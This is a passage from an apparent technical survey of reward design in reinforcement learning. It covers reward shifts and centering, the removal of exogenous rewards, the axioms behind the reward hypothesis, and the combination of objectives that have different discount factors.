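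Shaping can therefore fail to help if the program's starting estimates don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25-by-25 grid, using each state's highest achievable return as its potential. With that choice, the best action always has a shaped reward of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the best action should be easy to learn. But when all the estimates started at 1 or at −1, the program had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps. It did much better when they started at 0. Estimates of 1 forced the program to rule out every action in turn, while with estimates of −1 a poor action could turn out better than its estimate and the program could keep repeating it.

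*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports how shifting the reward by a constant affected a program that adjusts a search algorithm while it runs. The algorithm looks for a string made up entirely of ones. Negative shifts made the program change its policy more often, while positive shifts failed completely on problem sizes above 50. An earlier paper on the same problem, *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), attributes such effects to exploration. But the search normally ends when the algorithm finds the string, so a positive shift also rewards the program for taking longer. This change to the task may explain part of the failure.

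### Large common rewards

A large common reward can also hide the differences between actions. Naik and colleagues consider a cycle of three states, A, B and C, in which moving from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other moves give none. With γ = 0.99, the return is 101.01 from A and 98.99 from B. An error of 3% in either estimate is larger than the difference between them. Most of each return comes from the average reward of 1 per step, which contributes 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any state. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves returns of 1.01 and −1.01.

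In reward centering, the program estimates its average reward as it learns and subtracts that estimate from each reward. Naik and colleagues tested this on a queue, where a program accepts or rejects jobs that give rewards of 1, 2, 4 or 8. At γ = 0.999, the estimates it used to choose actions reached about 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it. They then made five versions of the problem by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. The program learned at about the same rate in all five with centering, but at very different rates without it.

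A running average of the rewards can be inaccurate when a program evaluates one policy while following another. In one test, the policy being evaluated earned 0.25 per step, but the policy being followed earned about 0.5, so the running average was too high by about 0.25. With γ = 0.99, that error shifts every estimated return by about 25. Naik and colleagues therefore also update the average using the error in the program's predictions, which gave a much more accurate estimate.

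Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward in 15 endless tasks with simulated robots and trained four standard algorithms on each. The table covers the five tasks in which the robot automatically returns to the start when it falls or flips over. It shows the percentage by which adding 100 changed the trained program's advantage over random behaviour. This advantage is the difference in reward earned, after subtracting the added 100. A value of −100 means the program did no better than random behaviour.

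| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −93 | −96 | −55 | −70 |
| Ant | −137 | −126 | −85 | −63 |
| Hopper | −54 | −70 | −21 | −28 |
| Humanoid | −106 | −132 | −114 | −46 |
| Walker2d | −50 | −69 | −44 | −44 |

Across all 15 tasks, performance fell in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm. Subtracting 100 had similar effects, so lowering rewards helps exploration only if the shift is not too large.

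Centering made the algorithms insensitive to these shifts. It also raised performance with the original rewards, by an average of 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. But the average for SAC depends almost entirely on one swimming task, in which performance rose by more than 2,000%. Without that task, the average is about 7%.

### Random common rewards as noise

A random common reward causes another problem, because a program may attribute a chance reward to the action it took. Dietterich and colleagues tested their method on a simulated phone network, built from five days of data on 105 cells. A program trained without the estimated outside reward reached its final performance in 165 steps. By then, a program trained on the full reward had achieved 73% of the same improvement, and it needed another 90 steps to catch up.

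Removing the outside reward can also slow learning. Suppose a coin toss brings an outside reward of 10 on heads, while the agent's own action pays 10 on tails. The total is always 10, so a single trial reveals the action's full value. Without the outside reward, the agent sees either 10 or nothing and needs many trials to estimate the average. In general, let X be the return from outside rewards and Y the return from the agent's own rewards. Removing X reduces the noise only if

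Var(X) > −2 Cov(X, Y),

where Var is the variance and Cov is the covariance, which is negative when one return tends to be high while the other is low. In the coin example, the variance is 25 and the covariance is −25, so the condition fails.

Dietterich and colleagues also built a task that violates the condition, with 0.235 on the left and 0.388 on the right. As predicted, a program that received only its own true reward learned more slowly than one that received the total. But two programs that had to work out which rewards came from outside did as well as the one that received the total. They had found outside influences that the researchers hadn't noticed.

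*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) uses the same division to derive tighter limits on how much reward an agent loses while learning. It assumes that the agent already knows which parts of the state it can influence.

### Why add rewards at all?

So far, the designer has started with a reward function, and the agent has added up the rewards. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of everything we mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of some reward.

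*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) asks what a goal must be like for the reward hypothesis to be true. It starts with preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. We can't add "see a door, open it" to "see a wall, turn left", so we can't state translation invariance at this stage.

If the preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected-utility theory, each history h has a utility u(h), and we could define the reward for each step as the utility it adds. But this reward might depend on the whole history. To make it depend only on the latest observation and action, which together form a *transition*, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called *temporal γ-indifference*.

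In its simplest form, the axiom applies when delay doesn't reduce the value of what follows. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent experiences history A or history B, and one of them is preceded by a transition t. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between having t before A and having t before B, even if it likes A much more than B.

The general axiom lets a transition reduce the importance of what follows by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. If t·A is the history in which t comes before A, then

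u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

The axiom states this equation as an indifference between two lotteries, so it doesn't assume numerical utilities. To get rewards from it, let B be the empty history, give that history a utility of 0, and call the utility of t alone r(t). The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

Applying this repeatedly gives a discounted sum of rewards. If γ(t) is the same for every transition, the agent ranks reward streams by their discounted sum, so translation invariance holds by construction.

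If the discount factor γ(t) varies between transitions, translation invariance can fail. Suppose one history begins with a transition that has a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, another begins with one that has a reward of 2 and a discount factor of 0.5, and neither has any later rewards. The second history is better. Adding a reward of 10 to both on the next date raises their values to 1 + 9 = 10 and 2 + 5 = 7, so the first is now better. A discount factor of 0 marks the end of a run, because nothing that follows it counts. This also shows why constant shifts can change the best policy in tasks that end. The rewards that Bowling and colleagues derive are unique up to a positive multiple. The designer may not add a constant to them, because the preferences also compare histories of different lengths.

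The axioms don't require an agent to care only about the total amount of money it receives. The square-root agent from the earlier sections satisfies them if the reward for receiving x is √x. So does an agent with exponential utility for its undiscounted total of non-negative payments, if a payment of x has a reward of 1 − e^(−ax) and a discount factor of e^(−ax). The person with the consumption habit violates them, because consuming more in the first year reversed their preference between two plans for later years. Under temporal γ-indifference, putting the same transition in front of two histories can weaken the preference between them or turn it into a tie, but can't reverse it.

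The axioms therefore restrict the effect of a shared past, but they don't show that the same extra money should never change a choice. Whether translation invariance holds then depends on how the rewards are measured. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, also questions whether people's preferences between histories should satisfy the independence axiom, since people often judge what happened partly by what else could have happened.

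### Combining objectives with different discount factors

Even if each of an agent's objectives can be written as a discounted sum, their combination may not be. In an example by Pitis, an agent chooses between work and play at each time step and adds the values of two objectives. Play earns a reward of 0.5 towards an objective with a discount factor of 0.5. Work earns a reward of 0.3 towards an objective with a discount factor of 0.9.

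| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent decides to play today and start working tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice, makes the same calculation and plays again. It therefore always plays, which is the worst plan in the table.

Translation invariance doesn't prevent this, because the combined value is still a weighted sum. Delay causes the problem, as it did when a planner averaged advisers with different discount factors.

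Pitis proves that no other way of combining the objectives avoids the problem. He requires the combined preference to satisfy the expected-utility axioms and to rank two plans equally whenever they are equally good for every objective. A theorem of John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values. Pitis also requires the agent to agree today with the choices it will make tomorrow. Suppose two plans are equally good for work but not for play. The combined preference between them comes entirely from play, so a delay of one date must multiply its strength by 0.5. For two plans that are equally good for play but not for work, the factor must be 0.9, so no single discount factor fits both cases. The result also covers discount factors that depend on the state and action.

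The agent can carry out its original plan if it remembers how much weight each objective has left. From the first date, playing on the second date is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so an agent that keeps these weights starts work on time. Pitis shows that this requires remembering only one extra number per objective.

This solution favours the preferences the agent had at the start. By the tenth date, the weight on play relative to work has fallen to about half a per cent of its original value. If the objectives belong to different people or generations, those who come later may object. Pitis therefore also proposes *historical discounting*, which gives up some consistency over time for more fairness between generations.

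### Preferences that depend on the past

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) allows earlier events to change what an agent wants, and examines how much of the past the agent needs to remember. Planning with the whole history quickly becomes impractical. If an agent can consume ten different amounts each year, there are 100,000 possible histories after five years.

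Haskell treats two histories as equivalent if they lead to the same physical state, each plan is equally good after either one, and they remain equivalent when the same step is added to both. The agent then only needs to remember which equivalence group its history belongs to. He proves that, under his axioms, an agent with less memory could not evaluate plans one step at a time.

For the person with the habit, this memory is last year's consumption, so there are ten possible memories instead of 100,000 histories. An agent that cares about the square root of its total reward has to remember the running total. An agent that ranks plans by the discounted sum of future rewards needs no memory beyond the physical state, and neither does one that takes the square root of each date's reward and then adds the results.

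The designer can then plan for any of these agents with the usual step-by-step methods, provided that the available choices also depend only on the physical state and the memory. The agent's preferences don't have to take the form of a sum, so the method also covers agents that violate translation invariance. Haskell proves his results for tasks with a fixed final date. How much of the history an agent can forget depends on its preferences, and an agent for which every past detail matters separately would still have to remember all of it.
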